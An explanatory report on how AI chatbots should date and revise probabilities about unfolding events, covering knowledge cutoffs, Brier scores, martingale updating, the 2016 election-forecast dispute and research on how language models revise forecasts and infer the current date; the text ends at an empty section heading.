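# How AI systems should state time-indexed probabilities about unfolding events

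## The dates inside a statement of odds

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude about elections, wars, ceasefires and markets while the events are still going on. The chatbots often answer with a probability, like "Candidate A has a 62% chance of winning." This number is time-indexed, meaning it is based on the evidence available on a particular date. News can make it wrong a day later, even if it was a sound estimate when the chatbot gave it.

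The sentence about Candidate A includes no dates, though at least four matter to it. The information date is the latest date covered by the model's evidence. The statement date is when the model gives its answer. The reading date is when someone reads that answer, perhaps seconds later or perhaps weeks later in a memo. The resolution date is when stated criteria settle the outcome, and the sentence omits those criteria too. A forecast's horizon is the time between the forecast and its resolution.

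These dates can be months apart. For example, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the model's specification page, *Claude Fable 5*, gives January 2026 as the end of its training data. A campaign donor might ask the model about Candidate A on 20 September, with web search switched off, and paste the answer into a memo that a colleague opens three weeks later.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | Days since the information date |
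| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 January | Training data ends (information date) | 0 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases the model | 129 |
| 20 September | The model answers "62%" (statement date) | 232 |
| 12 October | The colleague reads the memo | 254 |
| 3 November | Voters go to the polls | 276 |
| 1 December | Officials certify the result (resolution) | 304 |

The donor takes the 62% for a forecast made 72 days before certification, but the evidence behind it ends 304 days before certification and misses most of the campaign. The gap can also grow, because Anthropic does not plan to retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027, when its training data will be more than sixteen months old.

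"Winning" needs a definition too. Candidate A might lead on election night, lose a recount and win in court, each on a different day. Forecasting tests face the same problem. In *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark in which several models propose sub-questions bearing on a prediction-market question, the same real event sometimes received different resolution times for different models' sub-questions. The benchmark's rules now place a "No" at the question's own deadline. They allow an earlier time only if a binding constraint, such as a candidate's elimination in a completed vote, had already ruled the event out, and hindsight does not count. An outcome can also be public before its recorded resolution date. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for replaying past events as forecasting tasks, includes a question about a race in Monaco for which a race report was dated on the last day from which the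 models could still draw evidence.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) includes a properly specified question. The question asks whether the Trump administration will officially announce a suspension or termination of the 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026, and the model may use news published up to 15 January 2026. This gives the information date, the deadline and the event that counts, with a horizon of 45 days. Researchers commonly supply these details. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), each model received the question, the resolution criteria and the forecast date. Chatbot users usually supply only the question.

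### Where the number comes from

During training, a model adjusts billions of internal values to predict the next piece of text in its training data. Those values stay fixed after training ends. When a user asks for the odds on Candidate A, the model produces "62%" the same way it produces any other words, using what it absorbed about early polls, past elections and commentators' opinions. The knowledge cutoff is the date, as stated by the developer, after which the training data contains little or nothing.

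Developers publish cutoffs with differing precision. The model page OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a day, 30 April 2026, where Anthropic gives a month. Published figures also conflict. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, list the cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4.6 as January 2026. A help page, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, has it as August 2025. Careful experimenters therefore leave a margin: *When Do Language Models Add Value?* treats a cutoff of "December 2023" as the last day of that month and then adds a 31-day buffer. (What a model measurably knows about a topic may thin out even before the stated date, at what researchers call its effective cutoff.)

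A model can get newer evidence through retrieval, which means fetching documents, usually by web search, for the model to use when it answers. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tried two versions. In one, a separate model with internet access summarised what it found online about each question. In the other, the forecasting model could open Wikipedia articles as they stood at a chosen moment no later than the simulated date of the forecast. Retrieval moves the information date forward, but not necessarily to the day of the search. If a search on 20 September finds nothing newer than an August article about a July poll, the evidence on voters' opinions is still from July.

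A number may also come from a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events. On sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, a "Yes" share pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing otherwise. As Levy explains, a price of X cents implies a probability of X%. A trader who thinks the event has a 62% chance expects a Yes share to pay 62 cents on average, so buying at that price makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance is higher. Traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies buy shares and push the price up, while those who think it is less likely push the price down.

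People conventionally read the resulting price as a probability, but this has known problems. Li and colleagues point to work by the economist Charles Manski on why the price at which buyers and sellers balance need not equal traders' average opinion when their beliefs differ. The price also applies to only one moment. A chatbot that repeats "62%" from a market page is giving the odds as of that page's date, which may be from last year if the price was in its training data.

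A model's own estimate can be hard to separate from a market's. Levy trained small models to approximate the current prices of the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket, treating high-volume prices as the best available stand-in for true probabilities. A reader who sees only "62%" cannot tell whether the model guessed from memory, read this week's news or copied a price.

### Scoring a probability

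A single probability strictly between 0% and 100% can hardly be right or wrong by itself. If Candidate A loses, a 62% chance of winning may still have been the best estimate available, so judging a forecaster takes many forecasts.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

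The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

pᵢ is the probability given to event i, oᵢ is its outcome and N is the number of forecasts. A lower score is better. Five invented forecasts show the arithmetic.

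| Event | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate A wins | 0.62 | 1 | 0.1444 |
| A ceasefire lasts the month | 0.80 | 1 | 0.0400 |
| The central bank cuts rates | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| A bill passes | 0.70 | 0 | 0.4900 |
| A minister resigns | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 |

The squared errors add up to 0.7744, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.155. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and saying 40%, the share of these events that happened (their base rate), would have scored 0.24. The forecaster discriminated fairly well, giving an average probability of 71% to the events that happened and 37% to the others. Five forecasts are far too few to judge calibration.

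The bill accounts for almost two thirds of the total error. Suppose its sponsors had withdrawn it a week before the statement date, and anyone who had read the news would have said 5%. Using 5% for the bill would lower the Brier score to 0.057. A stale probability (one that later events or the passing of time have made out of date) affects the score in the same way as a bad judgement, and an examiner can tell which of the two happened only from the dates.

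The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), he wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by "hedging" or "playing the system". His version adds the errors for both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, double the scale now usual for yes-or-no questions. He also compared the probabilities in 85 rain forecasts with how often it rained. When forecasters had given rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained about half the time, so those forecasts were poorly calibrated.

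A little algebra shows why hedging does not pay. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot control the first term on the right. The second is zero only when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by stating the probability they believe. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. The same formula gives the expected penalty for an outdated forecast. If the evidence of late September supports 40% for Candidate A and the model still answers 62%, that penalty is 0.22², or about 0.048.

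Li and colleagues gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, with no retrieval or added context. On the later half of the questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, against roughly 0.216 for a constant forecast at the base rate. A forecaster 22 points out of date on every question would lose more than that advantage of 0.024 to 0.033. The result is weaker because some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Li and colleagues counted a question as "post-cutoff" if it resolved on or after 30 June 2025, but their own table lists later cutoffs for three of the four Claude models. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, has an estimated cutoff of March 2025 and had the best score of the six, so the modest advantage over the base rate is probably real.

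Statisticians often follow the meteorologist Allan Murphy in splitting the Brier score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus a term for how uncertain the events were to begin with. The World Meteorological Organization's guide to checking forecasts, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, calls calibration "reliability". It also separates "resolution", which measures whether outcomes differ when forecasts differ, from "discrimination", which measures whether forecasts differ when outcomes differ. This report uses "discrimination" for both, and "resolution" only for the settling of an event.

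### How other trades date their claims

Other professions whose published claims go out of date have long had rules for dating them. Weather forecasters separate the time a forecast is issued from the time it covers. According to the National Weather Service's *Meteorological Time Reference*, a forecast bulletin gives its time of preparation, its time of transmission and the period for which it is valid, all in one international standard time. Most airport forecasts go out 30 minutes before their valid period begins. Observations have their own times, so a meteorologist can tell how old the measurements behind a forecast were.

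Pollsters report the dates of their interviews, called fieldwork dates, because opinion may have shifted by publication. Guidance from ESOMAR, an international association for market and opinion research, lists these dates among the minimum facts in any published report of a poll. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) goes further in its code, revised in June 2026. Under AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards*, researchers who use AI for an analysis must also give the dates of the content analysed, which is almost a requirement to state an information date. AAPOR says it will censure researchers who fail to disclose their methods, even non-members, but the code covers only public opinion research.

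Intelligence agencies print the information date in the document. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote in the introduction to its annual threat assessment that it had used information available as of 14 March 2026, and that the assessment looked mainly at the following year. ODNI's press release, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), came out on 18 March. The cover of the Defense Intelligence Agency's *2025 DIA Statement for the Record* (2025) gives its information date as 11 May 2025. These dates are upper limits, and some of the information may be older. The March assessment's count of deaths from synthetic opioids, for example, runs only to September 2025.

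Database designers have the most exact terms for these dates. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) defines the valid time of a fact as the time when it is true in the world, and its transaction time as the time when it is current in the database. Only valid times can lie in the future, and nobody can change past transaction times. A "bitemporal" table keeps both. For the 62%, it would show 31 January as the date of the evidence and 20 September as the date the estimate entered the record. A revision to 40% would go in as a new entry beside the old one, so an auditor could later see what information the colleague had when opening the memo on 12 October.

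None of these conventions fully solves the chatbot's problem. A weather bulletin expires within hours or days and a fresh one replaces it. A pollster knows exactly which interviews took place. A chatbot's 62% has no expiry time, and the evidence behind it may mix January's training data with one article from last week. A dated probability therefore has to convey three things:

- **Its date.** The reader needs the information date, and the statement date wherever the two differ.
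- **Its likely movement.** A figure that typically shifts by two points in a month can survive a delay that would ruin one that shifts by twenty. The usual size of such changes is the probability's volatility.
- **What was not checked.** For Candidate A, the model had seen no polls since January and no current market price, and it had not confirmed that the candidate was still running.

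## How much a probability should move over time, and how models revise theirs

Suppose that today a forecaster gives Candidate A a 62% chance of winning, knowing there is a televised debate tomorrow. A good debate would raise the forecast to 70%, and a bad one would lower it to 50%. The 62% is consistent with these figures only if a good debate has a 60% chance, because 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62. If a good debate were 90% likely, tomorrow's forecast would average 68%, and the forecaster should say 68% today.

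Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale if its expected next value equals its present value. For successive probabilities of one event, this means

E[pₜ₊₁ | what the forecaster knows at time t] = pₜ

Clayton (2019) points out in *Election predictions are arbitrage-free* that anyone who revises by the ordinary rules of conditional probability gets this property automatically, because averaging over everything that tomorrow might bring gives back today's estimate. A probability can still move by any amount in a day, as long as the possible rises and falls, weighted by their chances, cancel out. If they don't, the forecaster has left out something already known. A trader could profit from the mistake by paying 62 cents for a share that will sell for 68 cents on average the next day.

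The property holds relative to the forecaster's own information, so it isn't violated if a campaign aide who has seen the debate questions can predict the forecaster's next revision.

### How much movement to expect

The martingale property also determines how much a probability should move in total, if movement means the sum of squared changes. Since the expected value of pₜ₊₁ is pₜ, the expected squared change over one step works out as

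E[(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = E[pₜ₊₁²] − E[pₜ²]

Adding up the steps from the first forecast p to resolution, all the middle terms cancel. What remains is the expected square of the final value, minus p². The final value is 0 or 1, so squaring doesn't change it, and its expected value is still p. Therefore

E[sum of squared changes] = p − p² = p(1 − p)

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin and the event "two heads", whose probability starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0 and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, for a total of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

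For Candidate A's 62%, the expected total of squared changes is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.236. The formula doesn't determine when those changes happen. A forecaster could stay at 62% all autumn and make the only change on election night, when the probability would rise by 38 points or fall by 62. That would be reasonable if the campaign produced no useful news. If half the total came on election night and the rest were spread evenly over the 44 days from 20 September, the probability would typically move about five points a day.

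The same total can reveal bad forecasting. A forecast that starts at 50% has an expected movement of 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a consistent forecaster has at most a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07, and their simulations suggest the true limit is nearer 1.31. Because some events really do approach resolution in tiny steps, no similar test can show that a single forecast moved too little, and detecting too little movement takes many forecasts.

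### Two worked examples

The kind of event determines how its movement spreads over time. Suppose first that Candidate A's lead in the polls changes each day by an independent random amount, with standard deviation σ, and that whoever leads on the last day wins. This is a random walk. With a lead of L and T days left, the chance of winning is

p = Φ(L / (σ√T))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve lying below z. A typical day changes the lead by σ, which shifts the quantity inside Φ by 1/√T. The probability then shifts by the height of the bell curve at that point, divided by √T. For a 70% forecast the height is about 0.35, which gives

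typical daily change ≈ 0.35/√T

The volatility of the polls, σ, cancels out. In a more volatile race, the candidate needs a bigger lead to reach 70%, but the probability then moves as much from day to day as it would in a calmer race.

Real polls also have errors, so some uncertainty remains until officials count the votes. If the possible polling error is as large as 60 days of drift in opinion, T + 60 replaces T in the formula, which makes a big difference close to the election.

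| Days left | Typical daily change of a 70% forecast, accurate polls | The same, with polling error worth 60 days of drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 30 | 6 points | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 11 points | 4.2 points |
| 3 | 20 points | 4.4 points |

A sports match or a legislative vote count, where everyone can see the score, is closer to the middle column. Most elections should be closer to the right-hand column.

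A ceasefire behaves differently. Suppose two armies have the same small chance every day of agreeing to one, and the chance that they do so within 30 days is 40%. The daily chance h satisfies (1 − h)³⁰ = 0.6, so h is about 1.7%. After 20 days without an agreement, ten days remain and the probability is

1 − 0.6^(10/30) ≈ 0.16

Although nothing has happened, the 40% is now wrong by 24 points. A model that searches for news, finds none and repeats its old figure makes an error, even though it missed no article.

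The steady fall is consistent with the martingale property, which rules out predictable revisions, because the expected change each day is zero. On the first day, the probability has a 1.7% chance of jumping 60 points to certainty and a 98.3% chance of falling by about one point. If no ceasefire comes, the squared daily changes over the whole month add up to only about 0.005. The expected total is 0.24 because it includes the rare, large jumps. Augenblick and Rabin give an example with the same structure, in which a politician loses if he makes a gaffe and his chances rise slightly with each day that he doesn't.

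Whether the probability rises or falls as quiet days pass depends on how the user words the question. If the question is whether an existing ceasefire will hold for 30 days, and the forecaster starts at 60% and assumes a constant daily risk of collapse, 20 quiet days raise the probability to 84%. The constant daily chance is also an assumption. If the forecaster was unsure how willing the armies were to settle, 20 days without a deal would suggest that they weren't very willing, and the probability of a deal would fall below 16%. If negotiators had scheduled their only meeting for day 25, the lack of a deal by day 20 would be almost no evidence either way.

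### When an old forecast is still calibrated

Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gave 70% on 1 September, about 70% will happen, even if nobody reads the forecasts until November. Age alone therefore doesn't spoil calibration over the full set of questions, but it does reduce discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate events that will happen from events that won't. By November, an up-to-date forecaster would give some of these events 95% and others 20%, while the September forecasts still give them all 70%.

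Using an old forecast raises the expected Brier score by the expected sum of squared changes in the probability since the information date. In the random-walk race with accurate polls, a 70% forecast made 30 days out raises the expected score by about 0.043 if someone uses it ten days later. With the polling error assumed above, the increase is about 0.014. By comparison, the best Claude model in Li and colleagues' test beat the base rate by only 0.033.

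Angelini and De Angelis (2026), in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, studied Kalshi contracts on 1,421 National Basketball Association games. They regressed the results on prices from 24 hours before the game and on the last prices before it began, where a slope of 1 means good calibration. The slopes were 0.977 and 0.985, both statistically indistinguishable from 1. The earlier prices were about as well calibrated as the closing ones but slightly less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.204 against 0.199. During play, when information arrives much faster, the closing pre-game price had a Brier score of 0.211, against 0.164 for the live price.

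These comparisons include every game, but chatbot users mostly ask about events that are still undecided. Imagine 1,000 conflicts like the one above, each with a 40% chance of a ceasefire within 30 days, and a model that still gives 40% on day 20.

| Conflicts | Number | Ceasefire by day 30 | Share | Old forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 40% |
| Ceasefire already agreed by day 20 | 289 | 289 | 100% | 40% |
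| Still undecided on day 20 | 711 | 111 | 16% | 40% |

The old forecasts are perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 conflicts. But people rarely ask how likely a ceasefire is after armies have signed it, so most questions come from the bottom row, where 40% is far too high.

News also prompts people to ask for forecasts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 ministers resign in a year, and a model gives every minister a 5% chance of resigning. Scandals hit 100 of the ministers during the year, and 35 of those 100 resign. Users ask mainly about ministers in the headlines, so if the model's information date falls before the scandals, it answers 5% for a group in which 35% resign.

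Calibration decay, which is miscalibration that grows as a model's information ages, can therefore appear even if the original forecasts were flawless. A test that scores a model on a fixed list of questions, including the ones that resolved early, won't detect it. A developer also can't fix it by shifting all the model's probabilities up or down, because a period without news makes a ceasefire less likely but makes it more likely that a politician avoids a gaffe.

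### The argument over volatile election forecasts

The best-known dispute about how much a forecast should move concerns the 2016 US presidential election. Over the last five months of the campaign, FiveThirtyEight, the forecasting site founded by Nate Silver, put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning between 55% and 85%. Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, thought such swings proved incompetence. According to an article in Nautilus, he repeatedly promoted his paper on Twitter as evidence that Wall Street traders could have exploited Silver's errors to take all his money.

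*Election Predictions as Martingales* (Taleb, 2017) treats a forecast as the price of a binary option, which works like a "Yes" share in a market on whether the vote share will end above some threshold. The forecaster must be willing to buy and sell at the stated price. If successive prices are inconsistent, someone can profit by trading against the forecaster (arbitrage). Taleb argues that the more uncertain the final vote is, the closer the price should stay to 50% and the less it should react to polls. Large swings far from election day would break this rule. His 2016 examples include forecasts that jumped from 48% to 15% while the forecasters spoke of great uncertainty.

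Clayton agrees that, for a given lead in the polls, more volatility pulls the probability towards 50%. But he points out that more volatility also produces bigger leads, and the two effects cancel, just as σ dropped out of the formula above. In an evenly matched random-walk race, the probability at the halfway point is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, whatever the volatility. He simulated a race in which polls moved by tiny daily steps and got swings in the win probability roughly like those of 2016.

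In *All roads lead to quantitative finance*, Taleb and Madeka (2019) replied that arbitrage methods apply to all binary forecasts. Their list of Clayton's "incorrect claims" includes his description of FiveThirtyEight as the paper's target.

Clayton has the stronger mathematical argument, and Augenblick and Rabin's limits support it. A single jump from 55% to 85% adds 0.09 to total movement, and the same rise in small steps adds less. A forecast starting at 50% would need more than fourteen such jumps to reach even the lower limit of 1.31. The range of FiveThirtyEight's figures therefore doesn't prove an error, though one election could hardly have proved much either way.

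Taleb's complaint does fit a different kind of forecast, the "nowcast", which treats today's polls as if the election were today. Suppose Candidate A leads by 4 points with 100 days to go, and polls typically miss by 3 points. The nowcast gives Φ(4/3), or 91%. If opinion also drifts by a standard deviation of 4 points over the 100 days, the combined uncertainty is 5 points (the square root of 3² + 4²), and the proper forecast is Φ(4/5), or 79%. On average, the nowcast will fall from 91% to 79% by election eve. Because this 12-point drop is predictable, anyone could profit by betting against the nowcast.

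The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked on a rival forecast in 2020, takes roughly this position. In *On the ethics of pollsters or journalists or political scientists betting* (2023), he notes that using simple poll averages as forecasts violates the martingale property, because some movements in polls are predictable. He adds that small changes in expected vote share produce large changes in the odds. To keep the odds stable, a forecaster can therefore hardly move the vote forecast, and one whose starting point might be well off has to start with very wide uncertainty. Gelman leaves open how wide is reasonable.

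Gelman's own group forecast opinion on election day itself. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) describes combining political and economic conditions, polls and a statistical model of how opinion changes over time. The last of these accounts for the drift that a nowcast omits. When a reader urged Gelman to adopt Taleb's adjustment, he replied in *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts and some other issues* (2020) that their forecasting model already allowed for changes before the election. But he conceded that, when fitted to past elections, it had given a probability of 0.001 to some state-level results of a kind that had been happening.

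A chatbot can easily make the nowcast error because articles about a race mostly report who is ahead. If it turns the current standing into odds without allowing for how the race could change in the remaining weeks, it will be too confident in the leader.

### How people and markets revise

Augenblick and Rabin applied their movement test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than the reduction in their uncertainty justified. Forecasters whose probabilities moved too much on one event tended to have the same problem on others. In prices from the betting exchange Betfair, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal after the economists removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. Probabilities from a baseball algorithm moved slightly too little.

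Too much movement on this test means probabilities tend to drift back towards 50%. This could happen because people overreact to new evidence or give too little weight to what they already knew. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Most daily news about an election is weak evidence, which may be why the forecasters moved too much.

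Live markets process public information within minutes, though not perfectly. Angelini and De Angelis combined minute-by-minute Kalshi prices with the timed record of every score, foul and turnover in 1,438 basketball games. They estimated each team's chance of winning from the state of play and compared changes in this estimate with changes in the price. When the estimate rose by 10 points within a minute, the price rose by only about 6.4 points in the same minute, or about 5 points in tense finishes. Over the next five minutes, the price moved another 2 points in the same direction for every 10 points it had fallen short.

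Some of the shortfall may come from the estimate rather than the market, since traders can see things the statistical model leaves out, such as a star player limping. The later drift is better evidence of a real delay, but it would have been hard to profit from because trading costs used up the gain. Prices lagged most in thinly traded markets.

These findings all come from one sport, where public information arrives as a score. The study includes no political markets, where news such as a court ruling or a rumour of peace talks takes longer to interpret. When a chatbot quotes the price of a busy market, the market's delay in reacting to news is probably minor compared with the age of the page where the chatbot found the price.

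### How language models revise

Researchers have tested language models for several kinds of incoherent revision. Most of the models tested are small or at least a generation behind GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. The methods would also work on newer models.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, built a test called EvolveCast. It uses 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts into a continuously updated community forecast. For each comment on a question, the researchers searched for news from the preceding week and kept the article closest in meaning to the comment, which gave 1,613 pairs of questions and headlines. They asked each model for its confidence as of the question's opening date, then asked again with the later date and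 the headline in the prompt. They compared the model's change with the change in the community forecast.

They tested six small open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable internal values). Three had extra reasoning training on material from DeepSeek's R1 model, and three were counterparts without it. The models' revisions matched the direction of the human ones (up, down or no real change) between 22% and 35% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. After reading the news, the models' forecasts were further from the human forecasts than before.

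The two larger reasoning models did slightly worse when given every headline since the opening date instead of only the latest. Asking which way the forecast should move worked better, with the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model matching the direction of the human forecasts almost 49% of the time, up from 34%. The headlines evidently contained useful information that the model had failed to reflect in its probabilities.

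Yuan and colleagues describe the models as too conservative, but their design makes the size of the revisions hard to judge. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so the smallest possible change was about ten percentage points, and a sensible three-point revision would appear as no change. The human forecasts were also rescaled, with 50% staying at 0.50 and 100% becoming 0.73. The community's change reflected everything that had happened since the question opened, while the models in the main test saw one headline. The finding that the models and the community agreed poorly on the direction of change is more convincing than the finding that the models revised too little.

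A model can also revise predictably while it thinks, with no news at all. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a separate model, GPT-4o, read each step of a model's written reasoning and estimate how strongly it favoured a conclusion. They then fitted a line through the results:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. It should be zero for a coherent forecaster, because the starting belief should not predict the change. A positive score means that high starting probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, so the reasoning reinforces the starting belief.

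The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4 on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and prompt had positive scores. All 18 forecasting scores were positive, 15 of them significantly so, and averaged 0.037. If one forecast starts 50 points above another, the gap widens by about two points, which is small for a single step, but the effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning.

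Errors by the GPT-4o judge are unlikely to explain this. If the judge's reading of a starting belief was too high, the next reading would tend to be lower, which would lower the score. Higher scores also went with worse Brier scores on the forecasting questions. When He and colleagues had two copies of a model debate a forecasting question instead, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. Debate may prevent the reinforcement, or the debate results may be too noisy to show it.

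This reinforcement is the opposite of what Augenblick and Rabin found in human forecasters, whose probabilities drifted back towards the middle. But those forecasters were reacting to months of real events, whereas the models were only reasoning. He et al. leave for future work how models revise their probabilities in response to outside evidence.

A model's probabilities can shift when it is asked the same question repeatedly. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer a multiple-choice question many times in one continuous list, so that each answer could influence the next. They read the probability of every option directly from the model's output layer. Because no new evidence arrived, the average probabilities should have stayed constant, but they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

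Starting the list with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the drift. The researchers also trained models to drift less without losing accuracy. The questions tested common sense, not forecasting, and a settled probability can still be wrong. Still, the result suggests that the first probability a model gives in a conversation may not be its stable estimate, and that a slightly different second one may not be a response to news.

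One possible remedy is for the model to keep a written record of its estimate. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) built an agent that searches the web in up to ten steps. At each step it rewrites a short "belief state" containing a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions. Murphy tested it on 400 past questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public data series. The questions had forecast dates in October and November 2025, and filters blocked later information.

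Murphy compared the agent's Brier Index with that of an otherwise identical agent that kept no belief state. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50.

| Model | Without belief state | Change with belief state | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
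| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 | −0.86 to 0.002 |

The gains came mainly from market questions, where the prompt included the current market price. Part of the benefit may come from more consistent forecasts. On those questions, the typical spread between repeated runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 9 points to 3. GPT-5.4 had no such reduction and no gain.

Individual runs could still change sharply. Murphy describes five attempts to forecast whether the website WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, which it did not. One run started at 50% and fell to 5% after a search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. The forecast rose to 65% when the agent found President Trump's executive order and a change on Google Maps, and it stayed there through several fruitless searches. On submission, the agent lowered it to 28% without any new search result, because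 it finally took account of the site's use of static maps that someone has to edit by hand.

The squared changes in this run add up to about 0.70, while going from 50% to 28% reduces p(1 − p) by only 0.05. One run isn't enough to establish a pattern, and this one did better than the average of the five runs, which was 57%. But a user who had asked two steps earlier would have received a forecast of 65% from almost the same evidence.

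Murphy also tried applying the rules of probability explicitly. For each search result, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not. A formula converted the ratio of the two ratings into a change in the odds. On 80 questions, the best version scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the agent that rewrote its own estimate and 63.1 for the starting probabilities alone. The formula worked best when it counted each result at about a third of its nominal weight. News articles repeat one another, and treating ten reports of one poll as independent evidence would move a forecast much too far.

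Each of these runs took place on a single simulated date, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent that reopened its belief state three weeks later would lower its probability of a ceasefire if none had happened.

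## What a model knows about today's date and its own cutoff

A language model has no clock, and it doesn't change as time passes after training. The company that runs a chatbot can put today's date in the system prompt (the standing text the model receives with each question) or give the model a tool to look it up. Without either, the model can only infer the date from its training data and whatever the user mentions.

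In a 2025 thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user reported that the model gave the right date in the Gemini web app but a date in May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Another user replied that the web app has tools that can find the date.

A wrong date can ruin a forecast even if the evidence is sound. Suppose a user asks on 20 September whether two armies will agree to a ceasefire by the end of the year. A model that takes the date to be 31 January will allow for 334 days instead of 102. If it puts the chance over 334 days at 30%, and the daily chance is constant, the probability for the time actually left is

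1 − 0.7^(102/334) ≈ 0.10

The model would answer 30%, although its own view of the war supports only 10%.

### The year implied by verb tense

Researchers at Stanford University found a way to measure what year a model's language implies, without asking for the date. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models the opening "In [year] there" and compared the probabilities of possible next words. After "In 1960 there", a model should favour "was". After "In 2040 there", it should favour "will". The implied current year is the first year for which

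P(was or were) < P(is, are or will)

The test covered 13 base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as chatbots. The implied year differed from the year of the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. It was too early for eight models, too late for one and correct for four. For example, three Llama models with data up to December 2023 had an implied year of 2022.

Asking base models directly for the year gave much worse answers. Base versions of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave years that averaged 2011 or 2016, depending on the model's size, although their training data ran to 2023. After fine-tuning on example conversations, both sizes answered 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to every year in those examples, the smaller model answered 2223. The year a chatbot gives therefore depends heavily on the dates in its fine-tuning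 examples.

Putting a date in the system prompt changes the year a model gives as the current one much more easily than the year its verb tenses imply. Researchers tested a small OLMo 2 model, fine-tuned with such prompts, on each year from 1900 to 2250. The model gave the prompted year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time, and the year they implied always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Among newer models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families, Qwen3.5-27B did best, giving the prompted year every time and matching it in tense 53% of the time.

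This test is harsher than ordinary use, because a chatbot's prompt usually moves the date forward by months rather than centuries. It also measured verbs rather than forecasts. Still, a model may repeat today's date correctly without having adjusted everything else that depends on it. Questions that name events instead of years may cause more trouble. When prompts named an event, such as the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics, the OLMo 2 models favoured the past tense even for future events.

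### Stated, self-reported and effective cutoffs

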